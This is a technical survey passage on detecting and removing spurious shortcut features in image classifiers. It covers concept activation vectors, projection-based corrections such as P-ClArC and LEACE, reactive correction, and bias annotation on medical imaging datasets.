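The overlap can also come from a badly estimated direction. The same team cut plasters out of skin images, pasted them into others and recorded how the activations changed. Covariance-based CAVs computed from the images before and after pasting had an average cosine similarity with this change of 0.41 on ResNet-18, 0.59 on VGG-16 and 0.45 on EfficientNet. For CAVs computed from ordinary images with and without plasters, the values were 0.17, 0.48 and −0.08. On EfficientNet, projecting along the ordinary-image CAV would remove a direction almost unrelated to the plaster. The pasted copies were imperfect, and averaging over single images lowers all these values, but the gap between the two sets suggests that the CAVs from ordinary images also encode other features.

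### How a probe comes to include valid features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear classifier trained to detect a concept can use valid task features even when it could separate the examples without them. They assume that a frozen layer stores the concept and the task features in separate activations, that the concept's activations separate the labelled examples perfectly, and that the classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If the task features help separate the examples nearest the boundary, the classifier gives those features some weight.

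In a four-image example, the first activation measures the lesion and the second measures the plaster. The two images with a plaster are at $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, 10)$, and the two without are at $(-3, -4)$ and $(3, -10)$. The second activation alone separates the pairs with a margin of 4. The direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a margin of 5, so the classifier uses it, even though the lesion activation is 3 in one image of each pair and $-3$ in the other. The difference between the pairs' average activations points along $(0, 1)$, so a covariance-based CAV would be correct here.

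Now suppose that the network responds only to the lesion, with weights $(1, 0)$. Projecting out $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes the weights to $(0.64, -0.48)$. The network loses 36% of its response to the lesion and starts to respond to plasters.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats. They started with networks that did not use the concept, so a correct method should have changed nothing. On synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the concept and the label were more strongly correlated. The same happened when the task was to recognise contradictions and the concept was negation words, except when the concept and the label were uncorrelated.

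Stopping the projections early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, the concept agreed with the label 80% of the time. When accuracy began to drop, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before the projections. A fall in accuracy after a projection therefore doesn't prove that the network had relied on the artifact. P-ClArC projects only once, so it avoids the gradual destruction of all information, but not the damage from the first projection.

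### What linear erasure guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a projection that gives the edited activations zero covariance with the concept label. No linear classifier can then predict the label with a lower average loss than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE achieves this with the smallest expected squared change of any edit that combines a linear map and a constant shift.

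For a yes-or-no label $t$, let $\delta$ be the covariance between the activations and the label, $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the activations' own covariance matrix. The edit is then

$$a' = a - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the filter from the discussion of CAVs, and $\delta$ is the pattern. LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the artifact an image contains and the pattern to subtract it. In the earlier example with activations $t(1, 0) + \varepsilon(1, 1)$, LEACE moves the images at $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$ to $(2.5, 2)$, and those at $(-1, -2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ to $(-1.5, -2)$. This removes the plaster's effect and keeps $\varepsilon$ in both activations, whereas P-ClArC would have erased $\varepsilon$ from the first.

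This precision depends on $\varepsilon$ being unrelated to plasters. If lesions beside plasters are more regular on average, LEACE must remove that difference too to reach zero covariance, even though it is real information about the lesions. The guarantee limits what a linear classifier can learn about the plaster label, but it doesn't protect valid features. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines, adds the requirement that the covariance between the activations and the task label stay the same.

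The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. VGG-16 has several layers after its last convolution, and these could respond to traces of the artifact that a linear classifier cannot use. Even a linear score can rank images with the artifact above those without it more often than chance, because the two groups' scores can have the same average but different distributions.

### Features that are valid for another class

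Suppressing an artifact direction can lower accuracy on another class that depends on the same feature, even if the direction is estimated perfectly. In the timestamp experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, the network needed digits to recognize the class "digital clock". Bareeva and colleagues give the example of hurdles, which a network may use as a shortcut for horses. Hurdles have stripes, so suppressing their direction could make it harder for the network to distinguish zebras from horses.

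### No other rule to fall back on

A network that stops using a shortcut needs another way to classify the image. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested a case where the network had not learned another way. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the class in 95% of the training images. The network's accuracy was 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group.

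Alavi then trained networks on edited images in which all four artifacts appeared at random. Training the whole network on these images raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, but refitting only the last layer of the original network raised it to just 19.0%. On bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 98.2% with full training and 95.7% with a new last layer. Freezing the early layers therefore did little harm only where those layers already provided valid features. Pahde and colleagues had suspected such a problem with the planted text on VGG-16.

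Alavi estimates that a classifier could reach about 73% accuracy in this setting from the animals alone. Most of the errors at 71.3% therefore reflect the difficulty of the task with these images, and that accuracy is not in itself a sign of damage.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing spurious features can lower accuracy even when the valid features remain intact and determine the answer exactly. They analyse linear regression without noise, with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data, and training produces the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in such problems.

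In their smallest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model with the smallest sum of squared weights gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0, because $z_2$ is 0 in the training example. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the effective weight on $z_2$ is now $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 2$, every prediction is correct, so removing $s$ can only reduce accuracy. If $\alpha = -2$, the effective weight is further from the true value of 2 than 0 is, so removing $s$ helps.

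In general, let $\theta$ and $\beta$ be the weights that produce the target and the spurious feature from $z$, $w$ the weight that the model gives to $s$, and $Q$ the matrix of average products of the test features, restricted to directions absent from the training data. Then

$$\text{error with } s - \text{error without } s = w^2\,\beta^\top Q\,\beta - 2w\,\theta^\top Q\,\beta$$

Removing $s$ increases the error when this difference is negative. This happens only if the spurious feature and the target are related in the unseen directions as they are in the training data, and $w$ is not too large. The result depends on data the developer has not seen, so the developer cannot predict it from the correlation between artifact and label. Khani and Liang prove that removal can increase the error even in a dataset where the artifact and label are independent.

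They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to recognise lipstick. One received only the photograph, and the other also received a label for earrings.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
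| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy fell only in the groups where earrings and lipstick were both present or both absent, as expected when a shortcut is removed. Much of the loss may therefore be intended, but part of it was avoidable. The team used the network that received the earrings label to predict lipstick in 50,000 unlabelled portraits, then trained a network without that label on these predictions and the original data. This second network averaged 83.2% accuracy, and reached 58.7% on portraits with earrings but no lipstick. Evidently the photographs contained enough information, but 1,000 labelled examples had been too few for a network to learn it. In a similar test with pairs of digits, the loss from removal shrank as the training set grew. Earrings remained visible in the photographs, so these experiments removed an extra input and did not change how a network uses a visual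 feature.

### A second shortcut takes over

Because of the same preference for small weights, removing one shortcut can make a model depend more on another. Khani and Liang give an example in which a valid feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training image, and the target is 2. The model gives each feature a weight of 2/3. When one spurious feature is removed, the weights of the valid feature and the remaining spurious feature both rise to 1.

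In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that correcting one shortcut in an image classifier increased reliance on others. They named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. They built UrbanCars, a benchmark where the task is to recognise the type of car, and both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the type. The classes are balanced, with 4,000 training images each. The benchmark measures how far accuracy falls below its ordinary level when only the background, only the object, or both are unusual.

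JTT gives more weight to images that a first network misclassified. In Alavi's re-run of the benchmark, it closed the gap for backgrounds but widened the gap for objects to 16.4 points. Li and colleagues propose a Last Layer Ensemble to correct several shortcuts without this effect.

Alavi explains such results with a linear model whose shortcuts are independent within each class. In this model, each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. For example, the car might contribute 3 towards the correct class, the background 2 and the object 4. A misleading feature contributes a negative amount, and the prediction is correct if the total is positive.

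| Misleading feature | Total before correction | Total after correcting the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Background | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Object | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The correction makes the model fail when only the object is misleading, because the background no longer compensates for it. The lowest total still rises, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that this improvement holds generally in the linear model, so worst-group accuracy over all combinations never falls as the developer corrects more shortcuts. It reaches 100% once the valid evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

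In the bird photographs, too, correcting one shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other was misleading. The background matched the class in 95% of the training images and the watermark in 90%. Accuracy on these images fell from 97.3% to 93.5% when the background was corrected, and from 91.9% to 86.2% when the watermark was. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background corrected, 85.8% with the watermark corrected, and 98.2% with both corrected. In the cat and dog experiment, Alavi added four more artifacts and corrected only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only uncorrected artifacts were misleading.

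In the table, the object counts for 4 both before and after the correction. A wider accuracy gap therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the second shortcut, although it does rely more on it in Khani and Liang's example. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can swap only the object in a set of images and compare how much the scores change before and after the correction.

The effect of a remaining shortcut depends on its strength. *MiMu* (2025) found that networks relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks in ImageNet photographs. Correcting for one shortcut also does not always make a network rely more on another. In Pahde and colleagues' skin classifier, correcting for pen marks lowered the relevance on plasters too.

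### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues developed reactive correction to limit the damage to images that do not need a correction. The image first passes through the unmodified network. A rule then decides which artifacts to suppress, if any, and the later layers run again with P-ClArC applied for those artifacts. The team tested three rules:

- The network predicts a class associated with the artifact.
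- A linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations.
- Both conditions hold.

They also suggest acting only when a heatmap shows that the artifact influenced the prediction, or when an expert decides to intervene.

An image may contain several artifacts. If the columns of $V$ are their CAVs and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation of images without any of them, the correction is

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - \bar{a})$$

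Removing every direction that the CAVs span also weakens valid features that overlap with those directions, and small overlaps add up. If ten artifact directions are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.25 with a valid direction, the response to the valid feature falls to $1 - 10 \times 0.25^2 = 37.5\%$ of its original value. With one such artifact direction, it falls only to about 94%.

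In a ten-class version of FunnyBirds, half of the training images of one class contained between one and ten telltale background objects. Suppressing all ten of these artifacts in every image lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6% on ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% on VGG-16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% on EfficientNet. When suppression required both conditions, clean accuracy was unchanged on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and fell to 83.4% on EfficientNet.

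For skin images, the team used ISIC 2019 with plasters, skin markers and reflections. The rules linked plasters to moles, reflections to benign keratoses (harmless rough growths), and skin markers to both. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on biased images, into which the team had pasted a reflection.

| When the correction applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
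| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Affected class predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artifact detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Requiring both conditions kept clean accuracy within one point of the original network, but barely improved accuracy on biased images for ResNet-18. The class condition alone gave the highest accuracy on biased images for two of the three networks, with gains of 7.8 to 27.6 points over no correction. One likely reason is that it applies the correction when the reflection has pushed the prediction towards an affected class, which is when a correction can help. On EfficientNet, the class condition lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

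Applying a projection conditionally limits which images it affects but does not improve a bad projection. With P-ClArC always active, EfficientNet's clean accuracy was 51.5% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the eight classes, was 8.5%. A network would get the same values by assigning every image to a single class that makes up 51.5% of the test set, so the projection had apparently left EfficientNet unable to distinguish the classes. On the few clinical images that contained one of the artifacts, requiring both conditions reduced EfficientNet's accuracy from 83.9% to 58.9%. Some of this loss may be intended, since the artifacts usually indicate the right class in ordinary images, but the condition cannot protect patients whose images trigger the correction.

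The two-class FunnyBirds test has a related weakness. On ResNet-18, the detector condition raised accuracy on images with the green box from 12.1% to 97.0%, and accuracy on clean images was 97.6%. However, all test images with a box belong to class 0, and the scores with P-ClArC always active match those of a network that assigns every image to class 0. The corrected network could therefore have reached 97.0% without using any features of the birds. On VGG-16, the projection pushed predictions towards class 1, and the detector condition lowered accuracy on images with the box from 27.3% to 3.0%.

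### When the detector errs

A missed artifact leaves the shortcut active, and a false alarm applies the projection to a clean image. Among 1,000 images, 100 of them with a plaster, a detector that is 95% accurate on both groups would miss 5 plasters and raise 45 false alarms. Applying the projection to every image would alter all 900 clean ones.

The detectors in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments were 88.6% to 100% accurate on held-out images. The reflection detector for VGG-16 was 93.4% accurate, yet correcting only for detected artifacts gave 27.6% accuracy on the biased images, compared with 56.8% for correcting everything. All of these images contained a reflection, so a perfect detector would have triggered the correction every time. If the detector's misses were unrelated to how hard the images were, the two accuracies imply that it caught only about one pasted reflection in five.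 This estimate is rough because P-ClArC also suppressed the other two artifacts.

The result by Kumar and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Because reflections in the training data occur mainly beside benign keratoses, the detector, a linear classifier, may have learned features of those lesions along with the reflection, and then missed reflections beside other lesions. Held-out images from the same collection would not reveal this error. A developer should therefore test the detector on each group separately, especially on images where the artifact appears with a class it rarely accompanies.

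### Telling the causes apart

Each cause tends to leave its losses in different images, and changing one part of the revision can help to confirm it.

| Cause | Where to look | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The bias direction overlaps a valid one | Clean accuracy by class, including the affected class | Re-estimate the direction from pairs of images, or retrain the later layers |
| The feature is valid for another class | Clean accuracy on classes that use related concepts | Correct only the affected class |
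| No alternative rule | Worst-group accuracy, compared with a clean reference network | Train more layers |
| A second shortcut | Groups in which another known artifact is misleading | Correct that artifact as well |

Measuring clean accuracy by class would have exposed the collapse on EfficientNet, because it was 100% for one kind of lesion and 0% for the other seven. To investigate overlap, a developer can plot where clean images fall along the CAV. If the classes that lost accuracy lie far from the clean average, the projection probably removed information used to recognize them. If overlap is the cause, correcting only the affected class will not restore accuracy within that class, which helps to distinguish overlap from a feature that is valid elsewhere.

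For related concepts, the developer can pick the classes whose scores the artifact raises most, as Dreyer and colleagues did with timestamps, and compare those classes' accuracy on clean images before and after the revision.

Low worst-group accuracy can mean that the shortcut is still active, that the network has no alternative, or that the task is hard. A reference network helps to separate the last of these from the others. Kumar and colleagues train one on images that all have the artifact or all lack it, so that it cannot predict the label. They then compute

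$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the revised network}}{\text{accuracy of the reference}}\,\right|$$

on the groups that contradict the shortcut. If the revised network scores 60% and the reference 80%, $\psi$ is 0.25. If the reference also scores only 60%, $\psi$ is 0 and the remaining errors probably come from the task. When $\psi$ is high although the network no longer responds to the artifact, and training more layers lowers it, the frozen features were the obstacle.

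Tests for other shortcuts should change one artifact at a time. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this on UrbanCars by removing only the background or only the object, and its correction removed the influence of backgrounds more completely than that of objects. The developer should record changes in the scores as well as in the predicted class. In Alavi's experiment with eight artifacts, randomising one rarely changed a prediction because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while a test based on the scores found all eight artifacts.

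Three artifacts already give eight combinations per class, and many of these will be rare or missing in real data. Pasting artifacts into clean images can supply examples of them.

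## Producing bias labels and masks with the model's own representations

Pasting a plaster into a clean image requires a mask of a plaster, and measuring accuracy by group requires a label for every test image. A developer who has just discovered an artifact usually has only a few suspicious images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues use the biased network's own activations to extend annotation from these examples to the whole dataset. Their method serves as the annotation step in the *Reveal to Revise* loop, and a person mostly checks suggestions instead of searching for the artifact.

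### Ranking images by a bias score

The procedure labels the known examples as containing the artifact and provisionally treats all other images as clean. It then repeats these steps until the labels stop changing:

1. Fit a CAV $h$ to the activations at a chosen layer, using the current labels.
2. Compute a bias score, $s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$, for every image still labelled clean.
3. Have a person inspect the images with the highest scores and correct their labels.

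The bias score is the image's position along the CAV, the same quantity that ClArC adjusts.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain a plaster, and the developer knows 20 of them. If the 100 highest-scoring images include 70 of the remaining 180, the developer can find those 70 by checking 100 images. In random order, the developer would have to check about 3,900 images to find 70.

The first fit treats the other 180 plaster images as clean, but this may do little harm because they make up only 1.8% of the supposedly clean images. If a plaster shifts the activations by $d$ on average, the difference between the two groups' averages is $d - 0.018d$, which is slightly shorter than $d$ but points the same way. The mislabelled images may distort an SVM more, because it is trained to put them on the clean side of its boundary. Unrepresentative starting examples are a bigger problem for both methods.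 If all 20 show red plasters, the CAV may partly represent redness, and images with blue plasters will rank lower.

The starting examples can come from SpRAy clusters or from the top images of a suspicious channel. When an artifact is so common in a class that it no longer looks unusual, Pahde and colleagues also use prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which group the images of a class by which channels contributed to the prediction and describe each group by its average. In heart recordings where half of one class contained an inserted noise signal, the two channels that detected the noise had high relevance in one group, which contained half of the test data.

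A variant of the score fits the direction to each channel's LRP relevance for a particular class instead of its activations. The ranking then depends on how much the artifact contributed to that class's score. This could separate timestamps that help the network recognise a tench from digits that help it recognise a clock.

### How well the ranking finds artifacts

Pahde and colleagues tested their methods on four medical datasets, each with an artifact that they inserted into a single class.

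| Dataset | Samples | Inserted artifact | Artifacts already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, skin images | 25,331 | Black microscope circle, in 20% of melanomas | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 | Timestamp, in 10% of images with disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | Higher brightness, in 10% of images with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |
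| PTB-XL, heart recordings (ECG) | 21,837 | Constant signal in one lead for one second, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle | None studied |

They measured retrieval on the three image datasets using AUROC and average precision (AP). AUROC, also called AUC, here compares the scores of images with and without the artifact. To compute AP, they go down the list and, at each image with the artifact, record the share of images so far that contain it. AP is the average of these shares.

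AP better reflects what matters to the person inspecting the list than AUROC does. Suppose 5 of 1,000 images contain a pacemaker and they rank 11th to 15th. AUROC is 0.99, because only 10 of the 995 other images rank above them. AP is 0.22, because the person must check ten false alarms before finding the first pacemaker.

The table gives AUROC followed by AP on unseen test images for CAVs from selected layers of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT).

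| Artifact | VGG-16, layer 4 | VGG-16, layer 10 | VGG-16, layer 13 | ResNet-50, block 1 | ResNet-50, block 3 | ResNet-50, block 4 | ViT, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Ruler | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
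| Circle | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| Timestamp | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Pacemaker | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| Brightness | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

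Plasters and brightness shifts were easy to find at every layer. Pacemakers, which are more complex, were hard to find with early layers and much easier with later ones. For timestamps on VGG-16, AUROC was slightly higher at layer 13 than at layer 4, but AP was half as high, so choosing the layer by AUROC would give the annotator a much worse list.

AUROC can also be high when the CAV has learned the class instead of the artifact. Suppose a fifth of the images are melanomas and a fifth of these contain the circle. A score that separates melanomas perfectly from other lesions but is unaffected by the circle would reach an AUROC of about 0.92, because most images without a circle show other lesions. Its AP would be only about 0.2. The measured APs of 0.83 to 0.92 are much higher, which shows that these CAVs responded to the circle.

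Pahde and colleagues also ranked images by the activation of the single neuron that performed best on validation images. CAVs generally did better. Several neurons may jointly represent an artifact, and one neuron may respond to unrelated features, as the watermark channel did when it also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers. A CAV can combine the neurons that represent the artifact and use others to cancel unwanted responses.

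For these rankings, the team used SVM directions, although they recommend covariance-based CAVs for corrections. The direction that best separates the images can differ from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations, as in the earlier example with plasters and noise. A developer who wants to find and correct an artifact should therefore fit both kinds of direction to the same labels.

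Some apparent false alarms were correct detections. Among the highest-scoring images without a label for the artifact, the team found rulers, pacemakers and barely visible ink that earlier annotators had overlooked. Some skin and endoscopy images that the team had counted as clean also contained natural artifacts resembling the inserted ones. The reported APs therefore probably understate the quality of the ranking. The experiment tested individual rankings with existing labels, so it does not show how many starting examples the loop needs or how much each round improves the result.

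### From a direction to a mask

The bias score is a sum in which each activation contributes $a_i h_i$. To find the pixels responsible for it, the program starts the backward attribution pass with these contributions as the relevance at the chosen layer:

$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. For activations $(5, 5)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, the starting relevance is $(3, 4)$, whose entries add up to the bias score of 7. LRP then distributes these amounts back to the pixels, as it normally does with a class score. The same calculation works for a single neuron if $h$ is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others.

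A developer can use the heatmap directly as a soft mask, in which pixels count to different degrees, or convert it to a yes-or-no mask. To make a yes-or-no mask, Pahde and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that divides the values into the two most uniform groups. For pixel values of 0, 1, 1, 7, 8 and 9, the threshold would fall between 1 and 7.

They checked the masks on the circles and timestamps, whose exact positions they knew. The table shows the share of relevance inside the true mask, followed by the IoU of the computed and true masks.

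| Layer | Circle | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 4 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.26 |
| VGG-16, layer 7 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.58 |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 0.32 / 0.08 | 0.44 / 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, block 1 | 0.55 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, block 2 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, block 3 | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.58 |

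The best layer for finding an artifact may be a poor one for outlining it. Layer 4 of VGG-16 had the highest AP for timestamps but produced the worst timestamp masks. Choosing a layer for masks therefore requires comparing each layer's masks with a few drawn by hand.

Pahde and colleagues found no reliable backward attribution method for vision transformers, so they divided each image into small regions of similar pixels and estimated how much each region affected the bias score. The resulting masks can only follow the borders of these regions.

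### Why the microscope circle has such a low overlap

The true mask covers the circle's whole area, but the networks responded only to its border. This is plausible because a uniformly black area has no edges or texture for convolutional filters to detect. Suppose the true mask has 10,000 pixels and the heatmap highlights a band of 2,000 pixels along the border, with half of the band inside the mask. The relevance share is then 50%, but IoU is $1{,}000 / 11{,}000$, or 9%. The measured values follow this pattern.

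The computed mask may therefore accurately show what the network uses but outline the object poorly. Whether that is a problem depends on the mask's purpose. A penalty such as RRR needs to cover only the border at first, because the network relies on it. But the network could later switch to another part of the circle, such as its dark interior, which the penalty would not cover.

Border masks are riskier for evaluation. If a developer computes artifact relevance with a mask from the original network's heatmap, the score will fall when the network stops using the border, even if it has started using the interior. Cutting out the masked pixels and pasting them into other images would add a thin ring instead of a black circle. An annotator would notice both problems by looking at a few masks, and could fill in the shape by hand or with a drawing program.

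### Corrections with computed and true masks

The team fine-tuned each network with RRR, using either computed or true masks, and compared the results with those of three methods that use CAVs. The next table shows clean accuracy followed by biased accuracy for ResNet-50, in percent. Reactive P-ClArC applies the projection only when a condition holds, such as the artifact being detected.

| Method | Circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
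|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| RRR, heatmap as soft mask | 87 / 44 | 97 / 77 | not tested |
| RRR, thresholded heatmap | 87 / 43 | 97 / 76 | not tested |
| RRR, true mask | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy for all three artifacts and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. P-ClArC lost 14 points of clean accuracy on the endoscopy images and 9 on the X-rays, although Pahde and colleagues write that every method maintained high clean accuracy. The reactive version of P-ClArC avoided these losses with almost the same biased accuracy, so they came from projecting images that had no artifact.

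With RRR, biased accuracy was 5 to 8 points higher with true masks than with computed ones. But RRR with true masks still helped much less than RR-ClArC, and it lowered artifact relevance for the circle only from 55% to 53%. Inaccurate masks therefore cannot be the main reason for the weak correction on ResNet-50.

On VGG-16, RRR worked far better, and the computed masks were nearly as good as the true ones. Biased accuracy for the circle rose from 25% to 73% with true or thresholded masks and to 70% with soft masks. For timestamps, it rose from 67% to 96% with true masks, 95% with thresholded masks and 94% with soft masks. The computed circle masks had an IoU of at most 0.14 on this network, so a mask of the circle's border was evidently enough to correct the network. RR-ClArC reached 64% for the circle and 95% for timestamps.

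A CAV can detect an artifact well without capturing most of its effect on the predictions, as happened with the vision transformer. The model's CAVs separated images with the circle from those without it with an AUROC of 0.97, and RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity to the artifact direction from 1.47 to 0.00. But biased accuracy rose only from 27% to 31%, compared with 59% for RRR with true masks. For timestamps, RR-ClArC did not improve biased accuracy at all.

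Adding the noise to every test heart recording lowered overall accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network then diagnosed a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the people who did not have one. The team may have averaged accuracy over all 23 conditions, which would explain the small drop, because errors in 43% of cases for one condition would lower that average by about 2 points. The false-positive rate fell to 32% with RRR, 9% with RR-ClArC and 2% with P-ClArC.

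The team inserted all of these artifacts, so they knew exactly which samples contained them. The experiments therefore test computed masks, but not how well a correction works with labels from the relabelling loop.

### Letting a biased network label its own bias

When a network helps produce the labels used to correct it, its bias is partly an advantage for finding artifacts. A network that relies on plasters has to represent them, which makes them easy to detect in its activations. The process is less circular than it may seem because a person still decides whether each image contains a plaster and whether plasters are a valid reason for a diagnosis.

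However, the person sees only the images ranked near the top. They can remove false alarms and add missing labels there, but they cannot recover a plaster image with a low score. The missing images may also be the most useful. If plasters occur mostly beside regular lesions, the CAV may include regularity, and a plaster beside an irregular melanoma will then score lower than one beside a harmless mole. DFR needs such counterexamples for a balanced sample, and a developer needs them to measure worst-group accuracy. The reflection detector in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments apparently had this weakness, because it missed most of the reflections the team had pasted beside other kinds of lesion.

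Ranking each class separately would bring some of these images to the top. A developer can also check a random sample of the images still labelled clean. If a sample of 300 contains no plasters, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time. A dataset of 10,000 images could still contain almost 100 missed plasters.

Human review is also less useful for artifacts that people cannot see. The CAVs detected brightened X-rays almost perfectly, but an annotator looking at a single X-ray may not know whether someone brightened it or it was already bright because of the patient and scanner. The annotator could instead check a recorded fact, such as which scanner took the X-ray.

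Ranking the images with a different network would avoid some shared errors, but a general-purpose network may still have others in common. BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, reports that its researchers found that several widely used image models trained without labels also rely on data artifacts, and that common benchmarks do not reveal this. Such a model might also mix plasters with regular lesions.

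Circularity is the greatest risk when the same direction is used to supply the labels, guide the correction and measure its success. An error in the CAV would then affect all three, and a TCAV score could indicate that the shortcut is gone when the network is only insensitive to the wrong direction. The vision transformer came close to this, with zero sensitivity but almost unchanged errors. Pahde and colleagues could detect the failure because they tested accuracy on images with the artifact inserted.

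### Marking whole concepts for removal

Concept bottleneck models let a person annotate concepts instead of images. These models first score an image on understandable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predict the class from these scores alone, usually with a linear layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, ask an expert to judge whether each concept the model uses is acceptable or spurious, and then delete the spurious ones.

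Deleting concepts is not enough by itself. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the background, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted ones that it can't classify well without them. In a test on Waterbirds with Post-hoc CBM, a bottleneck model that uses CLIP to score concepts described in words, deletion reduced worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%. After ordinary retraining, the model started using other background concepts. For example, it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo" for landbirds. "Bamboo" was still available because the expert had judged only the concepts the model was using at the time.

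Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore turns the marks into labels for the training images before retraining:

1. It records how strongly each marked concept is present in every image, according to the model.
2. It gives more weight to images in which these concepts contradict the usual correlation with the class.
3. It adds spurious concepts to some of the remaining images without changing their class labels.

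To calculate the weights, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, which removes any correlation between the concepts and the class. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of concept scores and class comes from the shuffled data. The weight of an image is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$
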